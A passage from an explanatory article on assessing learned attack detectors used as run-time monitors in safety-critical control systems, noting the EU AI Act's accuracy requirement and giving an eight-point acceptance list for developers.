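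Under these texts, a detector's accuracy on a test set is not enough to prove that a machine is safe. Article 15 requires a declared accuracy but doesn't specify a sufficient score. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in its provisions and aim to inform the standards and measurement methods that should address them. Under run-time assurance, the safety argument depends on the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller, so a developer who uses a learned detector as the monitor has to justify trusting it.

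### An acceptance list

Someone judging a detector for a control system should ask the developer for:

1. **The scope.** A statement of the protected model, the signals an attacker can alter, and how many of them at once.
2. **Results against an informed attacker.** Tests on whole flights or production runs that were absent from training, including attacks by people who know the detector.
3. **False alarms per hour.** A count from clean operation in realistic conditions, with the final threshold and alarm rule, including alarms that did no harm.
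4. **The full delay.** The slowest measured time from the start of an attack to the changed command, on the machine's own computer, compared with the detection deadline.
5. **A response for every phase.** A safe action for take-off, cruise, approach and any other phase in which the machine cannot simply stop.
6. **Proof of recovery.** The states from which the fallback controller can recover, and evidence that it doesn't depend on the data under suspicion.
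7. **Closed-loop results.** Crashes, stops and completed missions, with and without attacks, and with the detector on and off.
8. **A provoked-alarm test.** The worst outcome that an attacker can cause by triggering the alarm, once or repeatedly.
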